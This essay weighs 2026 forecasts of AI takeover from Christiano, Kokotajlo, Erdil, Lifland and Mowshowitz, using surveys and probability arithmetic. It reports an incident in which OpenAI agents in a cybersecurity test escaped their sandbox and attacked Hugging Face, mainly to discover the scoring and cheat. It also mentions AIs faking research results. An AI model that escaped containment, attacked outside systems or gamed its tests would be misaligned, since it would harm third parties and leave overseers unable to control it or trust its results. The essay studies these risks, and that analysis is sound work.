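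Early arrival could even be safer in some respects. AI that arrives soon will control less of the economy and the government, and Alexander thinks a takeover probably requires AI to be in wide use, unless it is superhumanly persuasive. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) and thinks it is too early to pause. One argument in that discussion is that people still wouldn't understand what is at stake. Another is that misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement, presumably because nobody can build on research by AIs that fake their results. AI might also solve the alignment problem as it becomes more capable. Christiano treats this as the main hope if progress is very fast, but it means relying on AIs that may not be trustworthy.

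Most AI researchers have not treated earlier arrival as much more dangerous. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, yet their mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

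### Closer, or more dangerous?

Eli Lifland's November warning that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months was mainly about the date. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland linked the warning to his much earlier median for an SAR. He called himself very worried but gave no probability, so his estimate could be 5% or 50%. METR's report, the main reason his median changed, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not whether humans could control them.

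Kokotajlo's view also depends on what companies do. He thinks that unless they slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be running the world in a couple of years. He does not think it likely that everyone will be dead by then, and he corrected Patel for introducing him as believing that AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years.

According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term in September, before METR's report. In his November lectures, he called the risk of an AI takeover high within three years and meaningful even within 6 to 12 months. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop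 the US military. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He stresses that no model or past record supports any exact number.

His forecast combines a date for superintelligence with a risk of takeover. He told Patel that superintelligence has perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down, and that the chance of a takeover in that time is significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing the second figure by the first puts the risk once it arrives well above 30%. His even odds fit this, since half of one third is about 17%.

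In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano put the chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The 2030 figure works out to about 2% a year. His current estimate for the coming year is about fifteen times that, although the two milestones aren't identical. In 2023 he put the overall chance of a takeover at 22%. He now puts it at 50% on the fastest path and lower, without giving a number, with realistic precautions. His estimate of the danger once AI arrives has therefore at most roughly doubled, and most of the new urgency comes from the earlier date.

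Some evidence from 2026 bears on how dangerous AI would be once it arrives. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it. Christiano argues that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles.

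In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but lists several ways such an incident could end well. An AI might lose interest in further control once it had its high score, or judge a takeover too risky, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it. He suspects that many people doubt Christiano's claim that a similar incident with a far more capable model could be hard to recover from. The incident is good evidence that models will break rules to score well, but much weaker evidence that they would seek power over people. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher estimated the chance that each of eleven traits would appear in some leading AI system by 2043, and seeking power was the only one rated below 50%.

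Mother Jones reports that most of the AI safety community thinks extreme risks such as an AI takeover are more likely a few years away than months away. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic but unlikely that humans will lose control during 2027. The community is small, and its members' warnings are not independent. For example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who has also warned that AI could soon overpower humanity.

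Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about speed. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that better software alone will set off an intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They also disagree about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice. If both accepted Christiano's even odds of a takeover after such an explosion, Erdil would put the chance of a takeover from this cause at 5% to 10%, and Kokotajlo would put it above 25%. A forecaster who accepts Erdil's forecast but puts the three-year risk below 1% must think that humans would keep control in at least nine out of ten intelligence explosions.
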